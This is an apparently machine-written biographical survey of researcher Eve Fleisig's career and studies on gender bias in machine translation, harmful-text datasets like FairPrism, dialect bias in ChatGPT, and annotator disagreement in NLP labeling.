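# Eve Fleisig: career and research on annotator disagreement and fairness in language models

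## Education, posts and collaborators, from Princeton to Berkeley and back

Eve Fleisig is a computer scientist who works on AI ethics and natural language processing (NLP), the part of computing that deals with human language. She earned a bachelor's degree at Princeton University and, in 2026, a PhD at the University of California, Berkeley, then returned to Princeton as a postdoctoral researcher. Most of her papers concern whose judgments a language model learns from.

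Suppose a team wants a program that spots offensive comments. It pays people, called annotators, to label thousands of comments as offensive or harmless. Several annotators usually read the same comment, and they often disagree, so the team combines their labels into one, usually by majority vote. Researchers call this step aggregation. If three out of five annotators label a comment harmless, the dataset lists it as harmless, and the program gets no information that the other two found it offensive.

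Chatbots also depend on combining many people's preferences into a single number. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers from a language model and pick the one they prefer. A second model learns from these choices to score any answer, and developers then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. In her dissertation, *Responsible Language Model Design for Complex Populations*, Fleisig (2026) describes language models as prediction plus aggregation and remarks that people rarely talk about the aggregation.

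### NIST and Princeton, 2015–2021

Fleisig's online CV starts in 2015, three years before university, with a research assistantship at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which she held until 2019. Her project there was VEMOS, which she describes as a Python interface for assessing the fairness and reliability of computer vision models. She and Gunay Dogan published a technical report on it in 2020.

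Fleisig studied computer science at Princeton from 2018 to 2021, graduating summa cum laude with a Bachelor of Science in Engineering and a minor in linguistics. Her adviser was Christiane Fellbaum, whom Princeton University's *Senior thesis spotlight* (2026) credits with helping to develop WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. In the summer of 2020, Fleisig interned at the language-learning company Duolingo, where she worked on BirdBrain, a model for personalizing lessons. In the summer of 2021, she interned at Google, where she worked on language research for new products.

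Fleisig's first linguistics paper, *Bilingual Lexical Access and Cognate Idiom Comprehension* (2020), looked at how English-Spanish bilinguals understand Spanish idioms. Some of these match an English idiom word for word, as *tirar la toalla* matches "throw in the towel". Others share only the meaning, as *de tal palo, tal astilla* ("from such a stick, such a splinter") corresponds to "the apple doesn't fall far from the tree". In 2007, Roberto Heredia and colleagues had found that English-dominant bilinguals read the word-for-word matches more slowly. They suggested that a close match activates both languages at once, which would slow people down as they become more fluent in their second language.

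To test this, Fleisig recruited 31 bilinguals aged 18 to 22 and placed each on a scale from −30 (entirely English-dominant) to +30 (entirely Spanish-dominant). In an online spreadsheet, participants read a Spanish sentence for three seconds, then saw a real Spanish word beside an invented one and typed the number of the real word as fast as they could. After *tirar la toalla* ("to throw in the towel"), the real word might be *secar* ("to dry"), which relates to an actual towel; *vencido* ("defeated"), which relates to giving up; or *pájaro* ("bird"), which relates to neither. Someone who responded quickly to *vencido* probably had the figurative meaning in mind.

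Fleisig threw out six results, three of them because of internet lag, and analyzed the other 25. The more Spanish-dominant people were, the faster they answered overall (a rank correlation of −0.56, p = .004), contrary to the predicted slowdown. But Spanish dominance made no detectable difference when the idiom matched English word for word and the target fit its figurative meaning (−0.16, p = .43). Fleisig's explanation is that English-dominant readers were already quick on these items because they knew the figurative meaning from English.

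That is plausible, but the lack of a correlation among 25 people is weak evidence, and a shared spreadsheet measures time only roughly. Fleisig called the results preliminary. She also noted that Heredia's team tested people in English while she tested them in Spanish, which might explain why the two studies conflict.

### The senior thesis on gender bias in translation

Fleisig's senior thesis won the Princeton computer science department's Outstanding Senior Thesis Award and a Sigma Xi Book Award in 2021. Fleisig and Fellbaum (2022) posted a version of it as *Mitigating Gender Bias in Machine Translation through Adversarial Learning*, which addresses the familiar problem of gender stereotyping in translation software. The English words "nurse" and "mechanic" have no gender, but a French translation has to give them one, and Google Translate made the nurse female and the mechanic male.

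Other researchers had attacked the problem by tagging or rebalancing the training data, which takes a lot of work and may be impractical for languages with little data. Fleisig and Fellbaum left the data's labels alone and changed the training instead. They borrowed a technique from Brian Hu Zhang, Blake Lemoine and Margaret Mitchell, who in 2018 had tried it on predicting incomes and completing word analogies. Adversarial learning, in this setting, means training a model alongside an opponent that looks for traces of gender in the model's work. It goes like this:

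1. Take T5, a general-purpose language model, and 100,000 pairs of sentences for each language, every pair with at least one gendered pronoun. Hide the pronouns in the English sentences.
2. Give each sentence a gender value, *Z*. Fleisig and Fellbaum tried two ways of doing so. The "gender direction" method encodes ten word pairs such as *he/she*, finds the main axis along which the pairs differ, and measures where a sentence falls on that axis. The simpler "pronoun" method assigns 1 for a feminine pronoun, −1 for a masculine one and 0 for both.
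3. While T5 learns to translate, pass its internal encoding of each sentence to the opponent, a second model that learns to predict *Z* from it.
4. Adjust T5 so that its translations get better and the opponent's predictions get worse.

The last step follows this formula for changing T5's weights, *W*:

$$\nabla_W L_P - \mathrm{proj}_{\nabla_W L_A}\nabla_W L_P - \alpha \nabla_W L_A$$

Here $L_P$ is the translation error, $L_A$ is the opponent's error, and $\alpha$ is a constant the researchers choose. The first term is the ordinary correction that makes translations more accurate. The second removes the part of that correction that would change the opponent's error, and the third adjusts the weights to increase the opponent's error.

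The underlying fairness standard is demographic parity, which requires the output to be statistically independent of *Z*. Translation can't fully meet that standard because a correct French sentence about a female nurse has to use feminine forms. Fleisig and Fellbaum therefore aimed to remove only the gender information that a correct translation doesn't need.

Fleisig and Fellbaum tested the result on WinoMT, a set of sentences with equal numbers of men and women, in both stereotypical and reversed roles (such as a male doctor and a female doctor). The table gives the scores they reported. BLEU measures how closely a translation resembles a human one, so higher is better. The male–female gap is the difference in F1, a standard accuracy score, between sentences about men and those about women. The stereotype gap is the difference in accuracy between stereotypical and reversed roles. For both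 gaps, lower is better.

| | BLEU | Male–female gap | Gender translated correctly (%) | Stereotype gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French, no opponent | 30.7 | 18.8 | 53.5 | 15.3 |
| French, gender direction | 29.2 | 2.7 | 64.9 | 9.0 |
| French, pronouns | 33.0 | 4.8 | 62.9 | 14.9 |
| German, no opponent | 28.4 | 27.5 | 53.7 | 1.5 |
| German, gender direction | 31.5 | 2.4 | 72.7 | 7.3 |
| German, pronouns | 29.9 | 10.0 | 78.9 | 0.8 |

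The gender direction method reduced the male–female gap by 86% for French and 91% for German. The paper's abstract swaps these two figures. Translation quality hardly fell, and it rose in three cases out of four.

In German, the gender direction method made the system much better at sentences about women, but it also made the stereotype gap almost five times as large, meaning the system depended more on whether the job fit the stereotype. The pronoun method did better on the stereotype gap but left a wider gap between men and women. Neither method was best on every measure, and Fleisig and Fellbaum suggest choosing between them according to what the translation system is for.

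One of their sample sentences shows both the improvement and a drawback. The ordinary system translated "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design" as if the developer were a man. The gender direction version used the feminine *la développeure* and the right pronoun, but it left out the designer, so in the French she disputes the design instead.

Fleisig and Fellbaum hoped the method would help with languages that have little training data, but when they tried it on Czech with about a tenth as much data, the translations weren't good enough. They also acknowledge that the method treats gender as binary and recommend that later work fix this.

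### Berkeley, 2021–2026

Fleisig started her PhD at Berkeley in 2021. Her CV lists two advisers, Rediet Abebe and Dan Klein, as does the biography on Underline's *Eve Fleisig* page, from the third year of her PhD. Her homepage from her fourth year and her 2026 Princeton biography name only Klein.

In summer 2022 she was a research intern at Microsoft Research, where she led FairPrism, a dataset for measuring harms such as stereotyping in AI-written text. Co-author Su Lin Blodgett also credits her with leading it. Back at Berkeley, she taught sections of the introductory machine learning course in 2023 and gave guest lectures on the ethics and harms of NLP. In 2024 she was a student chair for the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main scholarly society.

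In the fifth year of her PhD, Fleisig visited Dirk Hovy's research group in Milan at his invitation. On MilaNLP's *Eve Fleisig* page, she says that she trains and evaluates language models to serve "complex distributions of users with varied needs", for example by learning from "informative disagreement".

She submitted the dissertation in spring 2026. Klein chaired the committee, which also included Alane Suhr and Irene Chen. The dissertation collects papers she wrote with several groups, so it is a fair guide to who worked with her on what.

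Klein is her most frequent co-author, with seven joint papers in the ACL's online archive. He and Abebe wrote the 2023 paper on majority votes with her, and Blodgett and Zeerak Talat joined Fleisig and Klein for a 2024 position paper on annotator disagreement. She has also studied annotators with Olivia Huang and Harbani Jaggi, Berkeley undergraduates she mentored, and with Matthias Orlikowski and Philipp Cimiano, who worked with her and Klein on filtering out careless annotators.

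Fleisig worked with a different group on harms. Blodgett, Hanna Wallach, Alexandra Olteanu and Hal Daumé III were on the FairPrism team. Genevieve Smith, Madeline Bossi, Ishita Rustagi and Xavier Yin worked with Fleisig and Klein on how ChatGPT treats speakers of different English dialects, and Nicole Holliday was on the team that studied how people perceive synthetic voices. Jessica Dai was Fleisig's co-author on the theory of voting and RLHF.

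Some of her work falls outside these lines. In *Ghostbuster*, Verma, Fleisig and colleagues (2024) presented a detector of AI-written text that runs each document through weaker language models and looks for revealing patterns. At the time, it scored 99.0 F1 on student essays, news and fiction, 5.9 points above the best earlier detector. In *GRACE*, Sung, Fleisig and colleagues (2025) had people and models compete on questions whose clues get steadily easier. People were less accurate than the models but were better at judging when they were likely to be right. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied 23 expert players teamed with 16 AI agents over 24 question-answering matches. The mixed teams beat both people and AI alone, even though the players sometimes rejected good suggestions and accepted bad ones.

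Jordan Boyd-Graber and Yoo Yeon Sung are co-authors of both question-answering papers. They also share one of Fleisig's two conference prizes.

### Awards and the return to Princeton

Fleisig won a Graduate Research Fellowship from the US National Science Foundation in 2022, which paid for part of her dissertation research. She also held a Berkeley Chancellor's Fellowship. Her Princeton biography lists Outstanding Paper Awards at two NLP conferences, EMNLP and NAACL, but doesn't name the papers.

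The EMNLP award, from 2023, went to Huang, Fleisig and Klein for a survey of people who label data on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The NAACL award, from 2025, went to Sung, Maharshi Gor, Fleisig, Ishani Mondal and Boyd-Graber for a paper on AdvScore, which was one of ten outstanding papers that year. It was not for the position paper on annotator disagreement, which appeared at NAACL in 2024.

Researchers build "adversarial" datasets from questions that people find easy and AI models get wrong, but as models improve, they start getting those questions right. AdvScore measures whether a dataset is still adversarial. The AdvScore team compared 9,347 human responses with the answers of ten language models to track this change from 2020 to 2024, and used the measure to help build a new set of questions. Huang was lead author of the first prize-winning paper and Sung of the second; Fleisig was a co-author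 of both.

In 2026 Fleisig returned to Princeton as one of five new postdoctoral research associates at the Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) for the 2026–27 academic year. Her CITP biography describes her work as developing methods to make language models benefit all their users "when those users have diverse perspectives and varied needs".

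## Research on who is harmed by language models

Fleisig's work on fairness starts from the problem that an average score can hide harm to a particular group. For example, a company might test a filter for abusive comments on 1,000 examples, 50 of them about transgender people. If the filter gets 940 of the other 950 right but only 25 of those 50, its overall accuracy is 96.5%, even though it does no better than chance on comments about transgender people. Fleisig holds that an evaluation should record whom a system harms and how, because a single score shows neither.

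Researchers use the term "fairness-related harm" for harm to people as members of a group. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) distinguishes representational harms, such as stereotypes, from allocational harms, such as the unfair distribution of loans or jobs. Fleisig has mostly studied stereotypes, insults and condescension.

There is a good case for a simpler approach, a broad automatic benchmark that gives every model the same prompts, scores the answers with a classifier and reports results for a fixed list of groups. *ROBBIE* (2023), for example, measures bias as the share of subgroups for which a model's toxic or negative output exceeds a set threshold. This method takes few resources, and an auditor can repeat it on next year's model and compare the results. The fixed categories also resemble those in discrimination law. Reporting results separately for each group avoids the worst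 problem with averages.

Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025) argue in *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* that benchmark designers often neglect to define unfairness properly and end up with metrics that overlook context. The classifiers can also miss hate speech that is only implied and mistake African American English for hate speech.

### FairPrism: recording the harm in detail

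*FairPrism* (Fleisig, Amstutz et al., 2023), a project Fleisig led as a Microsoft intern, presents 5,000 AI-generated English texts with detailed human annotations of the harm in each. In one example, a person writes, "You're too pretty to be gay," and the AI answers, "Thank you!" A classifier given only the answer would miss the harm, which depends on the context.

The team drew on two existing datasets, ToxiGen and Social Bias Frames, and kept only texts about gender or sexuality. ToxiGen already had AI-generated outputs, but Social Bias Frames had only human posts, so the team fed those to InstructGPT, GPT-3 and XLNet. Half of the examples are chatbot-style replies, and half are continuations, as when a model finishes someone's email. To get varied replies, the researchers described the chatbot as "helpful and friendly" in some prompts and as "mean and rude" or bigoted in others. They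 then sorted the outputs into five levels of apparent toxicity and sampled about equally from each. FairPrism therefore covers a wide range of harm, but it can't be used to measure how often a chatbot harms people in ordinary use.

Three annotators judged each example, from a pool of 206 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. At $0.40 per judgment, the 15,000 judgments cost about $6,000. The annotators recorded:

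- how stereotyping and how demeaning the prompt and the output were, each on a three-point scale;
- the target group, and whether the text generalized about the group or was about one person;
- whether the AI agreed with, disagreed with or ignored any harm in the prompt;
- other problems, such as advocating violence, pretending to belong to the target group or crediting a harmful view to a real person;
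- whether the text would put them off using the system for a particular purpose.

Answers to the last question depended on the setting. In 1,394 judgments, the annotator would have been put off using an email-writing tool but not a creative-writing one, while the reverse was true in 750.

FairPrism keeps all three annotators' judgments of each text instead of a majority label. A developer can treat a text as harmful if one annotator objected, or require two, and researchers who model individual annotators need this kind of data. But to protect privacy, the team deleted the demographic details linked to individual workers, so a user can see that annotators disagreed but not whether, for example, women disagreed with men. The team also screened out workers who said that gender is no different from sex assigned at birth. The aim of making sure that annotators could recognize transphobic content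 was reasonable, but the screening removed one real disagreement before the labeling began.

The better of the two case studies compared three hate speech classifiers. The table gives their overall F1 scores and the percentage of texts each labeled correctly in several categories.

| | ByT5 | Detoxify | Detoxify-Unbiased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall F1 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Stereotyping only | 64% | 25% | 22% |
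| Demeaning only | 46% | 52% | 47% |
| Targets women | 59% | 46% | 41% |
| Targets transgender people | 78% | 45% | 49% |
| Targets gay people | 54% | 55% | 64% |

A developer who chose by F1 would pick Detoxify, which scores slightly higher but misses three-quarters of the texts that stereotype people without insulting them. This strongly supports Fleisig's position.

The other case study shows a drawback of so much detail. The team trained a classifier on FairPrism and ran it on 10,000 outputs from GPT-2, an early language model. The classifier found 1,140 texts that targeted women, nine that targeted gay people and only two that targeted transgender people, too few to learn much about how GPT-2 treats that group.

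The FairPrism team didn't set out to cover groups defined by race, religion or disability, and its annotators all lived in the US or Canada. The dataset also excludes allocational harms and cases where a system works less well for some people. Researchers have to request access by email and, according to Microsoft's *FairPrism* page, say whether they plan to train on the data or use it as a benchmark to beat. The worry is that developers would tune their models to one score and take a good result as proof of safety. Restricting access is sensible, but it gives up the easy comparison and open auditing that make benchmarks attractive.

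### Finding harmed groups without choosing them first

The FairPrism team decided in advance to study gender and sexuality. Any fixed list of groups leaves out those that weren't chosen, and adding combinations soon makes the list unmanageable. With 24 groups, there are 276 possible pairs and 2,024 possible trios, most with very little data.

In *Centering the Margins*, Raman, Fleisig and Klein (2023) tried to identify the people at risk of harm statistically. They drew on disability studies, where scholars argue that societies construct a notion of "normal" and that people further from it face more adversity. Their data were 20,589 news-site comments that earlier annotators had labeled for mentions of 24 demographic groups.

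The researchers represented each comment as a list of numbers showing which groups it mentioned. They then used a method called Local Outlier Factor to measure how crowded the area around each comment was, compared with the areas around its neighbors. A comment that mentions only women has many similar comments nearby, while one about a bisexual Hindu with a physical disability has few. The researchers labeled the most isolated 5%, about 1,000 comments, "demographic outliers". They also looked for outliers in the comments' wording and in how annotators had disagreed.

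To compare outliers with ordinary demographic groups, they gave each group *g* a score:

$$\mathrm{WMSE}_g=\sum_{t\in T}\mathrm{freq}(g,t)\,\frac{\mathrm{MSE}(g,t)-\mathrm{MSE}(\neg g,t)}{\mathrm{MSE}(\neg g,t)}$$

MSE (mean squared error) is the average squared difference between a classifier's scores and the annotators' labels. For each type of toxicity *t*, the fraction is how much larger the error is for the group than for everyone else ($\neg g$). The formula weights each fraction by how often the group faces that type of toxicity, then adds them up. A positive score means the classifier does worse on the group.

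Perspective API, a widely used toxicity detector from Jigsaw, performed worse on demographic outliers than on any of the broad marginalized groups in the comparison, such as people of color. The largest gap was for attacks on someone's identity, where the error was 70.4% higher for outliers. For general toxicity, it was 35.6% higher. But a classifier from Meta had 2.06% less error on demographic outliers than on other comments. Its main weakness was unusual wording, which raised its error by 35.2%.

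Being statistically unusual is only a rough proxy for being marginalized. Women are mentioned too often in the data to be outliers, yet FairPrism's annotators identified women as the target more often than any other group. A comment can also be unusual simply because it lists many groups. The demographic outliers mentioned 3.7 identities on average, compared with 1.53 for other comments. The method is also based on the people a comment mentions, who may not include its author.

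The mix of comments could also explain part of the 70.4%. The outliers contained far more severe identity attacks, and a classifier can have a larger average error on a batch of comments because fewer of them are obviously harmless. Raman and colleagues call it unsurprising that a model does worse on the kind of data it has seen least. They also acknowledge that they counted a comment as mentioning a group only if more than half of its annotators thought so, which may hide the minority's view.

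Outlier detection is best used to point auditors to comments that a classifier may handle badly. It needs no demographic labels when it works from wording alone. A person still has to find out who the comments are about and whether the errors hurt those people.

### ChatGPT and dialects of English

People can also be harmed by how a model talks to them. In *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024) compared ChatGPT's replies to "standard" American and British English with its replies to eight other varieties: African American, Indian, Irish, Jamaican, Kenyan, Nigerian, Scottish and Singaporean. In a plain-language summary the same year, they noted that only 15% of ChatGPT's users were in the US, while over a billion people worldwide speak varieties such as Indian or Nigerian English.

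They first checked whether the model answered people in their own variety of English. They gave GPT-3.5 Turbo about 50 informal messages in each variety, taken from letters, texts and social media, and counted ten distinctive features, such as leaving out "a" or "the" in Kenyan English. The replies contained 78% as many of these features as the messages for standard American English, 72% for standard British English, 16% for Indian English and 2% for Jamaican English. Varieties with more potential speakers kept more of their features, perhaps because the training data contained more text in those varieties. GPT-3.5 also tended to switch to American spelling, even with British users.

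Native speakers of each variety then rated replies on five-point scales. Compared with replies to standard English, they rated GPT-3.5's ordinary replies to the other varieties as:

- 19% more stereotyping;
- 25% more demeaning;
- 15% more condescending;
- 9% worse at understanding the message.

They also found the replies 10% more respectful, which Fleisig and colleagues hadn't expected. Reactions varied a lot. One Jamaican speaker was impressed that ChatGPT understood so much patois, while a Singaporean found its exaggerated Singlish "slightly cringeworthy".

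Asking GPT-3.5 to imitate the user's style made these problems worse, increasing stereotyping by 9% and reducing comprehension by 6%. GPT-4's imitations showed 10% better comprehension than GPT-3.5's but 18% more stereotyping across the ten varieties overall. Stereotyping rose by 39% for the two standard varieties and 14% for the other eight, so the gap between the two groups narrowed only because speakers of the standard varieties got worse replies.

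Speakers in the study rated replies to their own variety, so some of the difference in ratings may come from the raters rather than the model. The messages also came from different kinds of sources, and most raters lived in Europe or North America. Still, Nigerians, for example, are probably the only people who can judge whether a reply to a Nigerian sounds condescending to them.

African American English was an exception, because replies to it were no more stereotyping than replies to standard English. Yet Science News' *AI generates harsher punishments for people who use Black dialect* (2024) describes research in which models associated the dialect's speakers with words like "suspicious" and "aggressive". Fleisig and colleagues wondered whether OpenAI had worked on its models' replies to African American English. The findings may also differ because the other researchers asked models to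 judge a speaker, while Fleisig's team studied the models' replies, which can be polite even when a model judges the speaker negatively.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are long out of date, but researchers keep finding dialect bias in newer models. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) tested 19 models from nine organizations. All 19 rated texts in African American English as less professional and their writers as less educated, and 18 rated the texts as more toxic. A developer who replaces human annotators with such a model will build its bias into the labels.

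*From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) found a similar bias in all ten models it tested when they described speakers of African American English as potential roommates, and in nine when the speakers were described as neighbors. According to *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026), the bias grows when a model processes standard and African American English together. The problem extends beyond English. *Some Dialects Are More Equal Than Others* (2026) examines Arabic dialects and cites similar findings for German ones.

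Dialect can affect accuracy too. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) took questions that models had answered correctly in standard American English and reworded them in other varieties. When questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, were reworded in Chicano English, the models got 4.8% to 10.7% of them wrong. Because the models had answered all the original questions correctly, any rewording could only lower their scores, so dialect may not account for the whole drop.

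Together, these studies show that dialect bias persists in later models than the ones Fleisig tested. Because they measure models' judgments and accuracy, they don't show whether native speakers would still find the replies as stereotyping or condescending as they did in 2024. The cause of the bias is also unsettled. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) examines whether chatbots learn to use standard English from the example answers they imitate in training or from people's preferences between answers.

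### How listeners hear synthetic voices

In a later study with the linguist Nicole Holliday and others, Fleisig examined how people perceive AI voices. The team played 201 American listeners the same sentence about rainbows in nine OpenAI voices. The listeners knew that the voices were artificial but still attributed consistent personalities to them, along with an age, a gender and sometimes a race. They thought "coral" sounded the oldest of the feminine voices and rated it the least friendly, competent and trustworthy of all nine. They rated the two youngest-sounding voices, "nova" and "echo", highly on nearly every trait. The listeners' own gender, age, race and region did not significantly affect these personality ratings.

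The researchers also looked at a small sample of 15 popular software projects for each voice, and many of the uses fit the stereotypes. Developers chose the British-sounding "fable" for history and fantasy. "Shimmer", the voice listeners were most likely to hear as Black, was the only one the researchers found in adult content. The concern is that developers will keep matching voices to stereotypes and that listeners will then apply those stereotypes to real people who sound similar.

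## Annotator disagreement: noise to remove or information to keep

Most datasets record one label per text, and for many tasks that is the right choice. If five people check whether a photo shows a cat, each is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 94% of the time. Comparing annotators' labels also exposes spam annotations. In *When the Majority is Wrong*, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) accept this reasoning where the right answer is clear, because annotators who disagree with nearly everyone else were probably not paying attention.

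Some disagreement is error, even in difficult language tasks. *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (2026), which concerns the unstated links between sentences, notes that annotators sometimes differ because one of them has misinterpreted something. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate speech datasets, supports single labels when the designers want everyone to apply the same rule, but calls them counterproductive when the aim is to capture a range of opinion. It counts 48 datasets that use a simple majority vote.

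Fleisig's objection concerns tasks where the answer depends on who is judging. Suppose five annotators rate a comment from 0 (not at all offensive) to 4 (very offensive), and their ratings are 0, 0, 0, 1 and 4. The average is 1, and the majority label is "not offensive". But the 4 may come from the only annotator who belongs to the group the comment is about. That person may recognize an insult the others missed and has the most to lose if the comment stays up. Hiring more annotators at random wouldn't help, because a group that makes up 2% of the pool would still be outvoted whenever the other 98% agree.

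### Predicting the target group's ratings

A platform can't ask members of every group about every comment, so Fleisig, Abebe and Klein built a system to estimate what they would say. They used social media comments that Deepak Kumar and colleagues had collected in 2021. Five people had rated each comment, and each person had rated about 20. The annotators had also given demographic details and answered a short survey about their online experiences. The system works like this:

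1. The first module, built on a language model called RoBERTa, reads a description of an annotator followed by a comment. The description might say that the reader is a parent, has a bachelor's degree and thinks toxic comments are frequently a problem. The module learns to predict that person's rating.
2. The second module, built on GPT-2, reads the comment and writes down which groups it targets.
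3. The system converts variants such as "Latinx folks" and "Hispanic people" to a single name, then looks for annotators whose descriptions match.
4. The first module predicts those annotators' ratings, which together give an estimate of the target group's opinion.

The list of group names in step 3 came from FairPrism, so Fleisig's work on harm fed directly into her work on disagreement.

The table shows the first module's mean absolute error (MAE), the average distance between predicted and actual values. Lower is better. The last column shows the error in predicting how much a comment's annotators disagreed. Such predictions could help a platform send divisive comments to a human moderator.

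| Information given to the model | Individual ratings | Average rating per comment | Variance among annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment only | 0.88 | 0.49 | 1.16 |
| Comment and annotator ID | 0.92 | 0.51 | 1.11 |
| Comment and demographics | 0.79 | 0.44 | 1.01 |
| Comment and survey answers | 0.79 | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| Comment, demographics and survey answers | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.78 |

For the target group's average rating, the full system reduced the error from 0.76 to 0.59.

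The second module is the weaker one. It named exactly the right groups for 58% of the 100 comments the researchers checked by hand, and at least partly the right ones for 81%. Kumar's dataset doesn't record target groups, so the 0.59 covers whichever groups the module named, including wrong ones. The paper doesn't report how often the system correctly flags a comment on which the target group and the majority disagree, which is its main purpose. Transgender people were among the annotators whose ratings the system predicted worst, with an error above 1.24.

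A system that Mitchell Gordon and colleagues built in 2022 predicted individual ratings more accurately than Fleisig's when it had annotator IDs. It lets a moderator choose the makeup of a "jury" of annotators and predicts the jury's verdict. With demographics and annotator IDs, Gordon's model had an error of 0.61 on Kumar's data, compared with 0.80 for Fleisig's. Without the IDs, Fleisig's model did slightly better, with an error of 0.77 compared with 0.81 for Gordon's. Fleisig and colleagues suggest that their language model learns more from a description in words than from an arbitrary ID number.

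Later work suggests that dissenters are difficult to predict, which is a problem for a system meant to recover minority opinions. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 15 algorithms on 46 datasets. Predictions tended to be worse for annotators who disagreed more with the others, and the researchers found no significant benefit from having more of an annotator's ratings. They deliberately left out demographics, so Fleisig's system might do better.

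Fleisig, Abebe and Klein warn that modeling is no substitute for recruiting enough members of minority groups, and that it risks treating a group as if it had one opinion. They suggest using the predictions to find comments that members of a particular community should judge for themselves. The system failed to name exactly the right groups for 42 of 100 comments, so it shouldn't be used for much more than that.

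### Bias, expertise and acceptable disagreement

Perspectivism is an approach to data labeling that treats variation among annotators as meaningful information. In *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024), Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues defend this approach and criticize some of its practices.

The paper first argues that researchers confuse two meanings of "bias" and so treat dissent as a defect. In statistics, an annotator is biased if their labels are far from the presumed truth, which in practice usually means the average label. In everyday speech, a biased person is prejudiced. In the invented example, the person who answered 4 is statistically biased, but if anyone is prejudiced, it may be the other four annotators.

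They also argue that lived experience can be a form of expertise. Dataset builders rarely recruit people for what they know from living in a community, though no one would ask untrained people to label medical records. Fleisig's 2023 paper cites a study of gang-related tweets in which people who knew the community's language made better-informed judgments than people who didn't. Fleisig and her co-authors therefore describe a range from "democratic" labeling, where everyone's opinion counts equally, to "expert-driven" labeling, and ask researchers to say where each task belongs on it. Stating this choice is more honest than defaulting to a majority vote, but it doesn't settle whose experience counts when members of the same group disagree.

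Annotators can disagree about more than taste or politics, such as whether a picture of a bird counts as a "bird". In an experiment the paper describes, people were less likely to say that an outfit broke a dress code than to say that it had the features the code banned. They seem to have considered what would happen to the wearer. Fleisig and colleagues therefore recommend telling annotators what their labels are for.

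They don't think every answer is acceptable. An annotator could reasonably label a painting of a bird "painting" or "bird", but not "cat". Limits are harder to set for hate speech, but if researchers don't set them, the majority does, and no one has to defend the result. The FairPrism team set such a limit by screening workers by their views on gender, and because the team stated this openly, critics can dispute it. The paper gives no rule for where to set limits, but it points to work on similar questions in other fields, including social choice theory, which studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision.

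The paper argues that personalizing answers to each user's preferences does not avoid the problem, because a developer still has to decide which preferences to serve. It is helpful to adjust a scientific explanation to a student's level, but not to support misinformation that a user already believes.

### Do demographics explain disagreement?

The 2023 system is based on the assumption that knowing someone's background helps to predict their ratings. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues tested this in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023), using 111,780 ratings from Kumar's data. The ecological fallacy is the mistake of inferring an individual's behavior from their group's average. Their model had a separate component for each of 5,002 annotators, trained on that person's ratings. They then added components shared by everyone of the same gender, age group, education level or sexual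 orientation. These did not significantly improve the model, and did no better than components for groups assigned at random.

The two results are compatible. Fleisig's team measured how much demographics help when nothing else is known about the annotator, while Orlikowski's team already had each person's ratings. Orlikowski's team tested only one attribute at a time and didn't test race, the most useful demographic detail in Fleisig's paper. But adding only race to the comment left the error of Fleisig's model at 0.88.

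A second study, *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025), weakens the case for demographics more than the first. The researchers trained the language model Llama 3 on five tasks, including judging offensiveness and politeness. Adding age, gender, race and education improved its predictions for annotators it had seen in training, though annotator IDs helped much more. Demographics made almost no difference for new annotators, where they should be most useful. The gains came mainly from annotators with a unique combination of attributes, which suggests the model was using the descriptions to identify individual annotators.

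The same thing may have happened in Fleisig's 2023 study. Kumar's dataset had no annotator IDs, so Fleisig's team assigned one to each distinct set of demographic and survey answers. Fewer than 9% of those sets belonged to more than one person, so a full set of answers usually identified a single annotator. If the same people appear in the training and test data, as is likely when researchers divide a dataset by comment, the model could have learned some individuals' habits. That wouldn't explain why numerical IDs made its predictions worse. Orlikowski and colleagues don't resolve the conflict, but they suggest that the datasets or model designs may be responsible.

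Fleisig's later work gives demographics a smaller role. *Accurate and Data-Efficient Toxicity Prediction when Annotators Disagree* (Jaggi, Murali et al., 2024), which she co-wrote, used Kumar's data and matched Gordon's error of 0.61. With three of the four models tested, adding demographics to people's past ratings and survey answers reduced the error by only 0.01. The paper concludes that demographics may not add much beyond the survey, but with the best model they reduced the error from 0.69 to 0.61. The team also found that survey answers can predict race and gender better than chance, so avoiding demographic questions doesn't fully protect privacy.

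*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), which Fleisig co-wrote, measured the influence of people's backgrounds more directly. In the study, 100 Americans rated the same 150 chatbot prompts from 0 (benign) to 100 (maximum potential harm). Many prompts were borderline, such as a question about which objects the academic literature on self-harm mentions most often. Demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when the analysis allowed for combinations of traits. Features of the prompts explained 27.3%. The comparison somewhat understates the importance of raters' traits, because the researchers chose prompts that ranged from harmless to extreme.

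GPT-4.1 predicted a person's ratings more accurately when it was given examples of that person's other ratings (an error of 0.196 on a scale from 0 to 1) than when it was given the group's average ratings (0.254). This supports Fleisig's view that averages discard information. It also suggests that a person's own ratings predict their other ratings much better than their demographic profile does.

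Recent evidence on how much demographics affect annotators' labels is mixed. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports a strong demographic signal in Kumar's data, especially for age, but a weak one in a dataset on chatbot safety. According to *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of the field, demographics affect labels most in tasks with a social dimension and don't consistently explain differences in other tasks, such as judging whether two words are similar.

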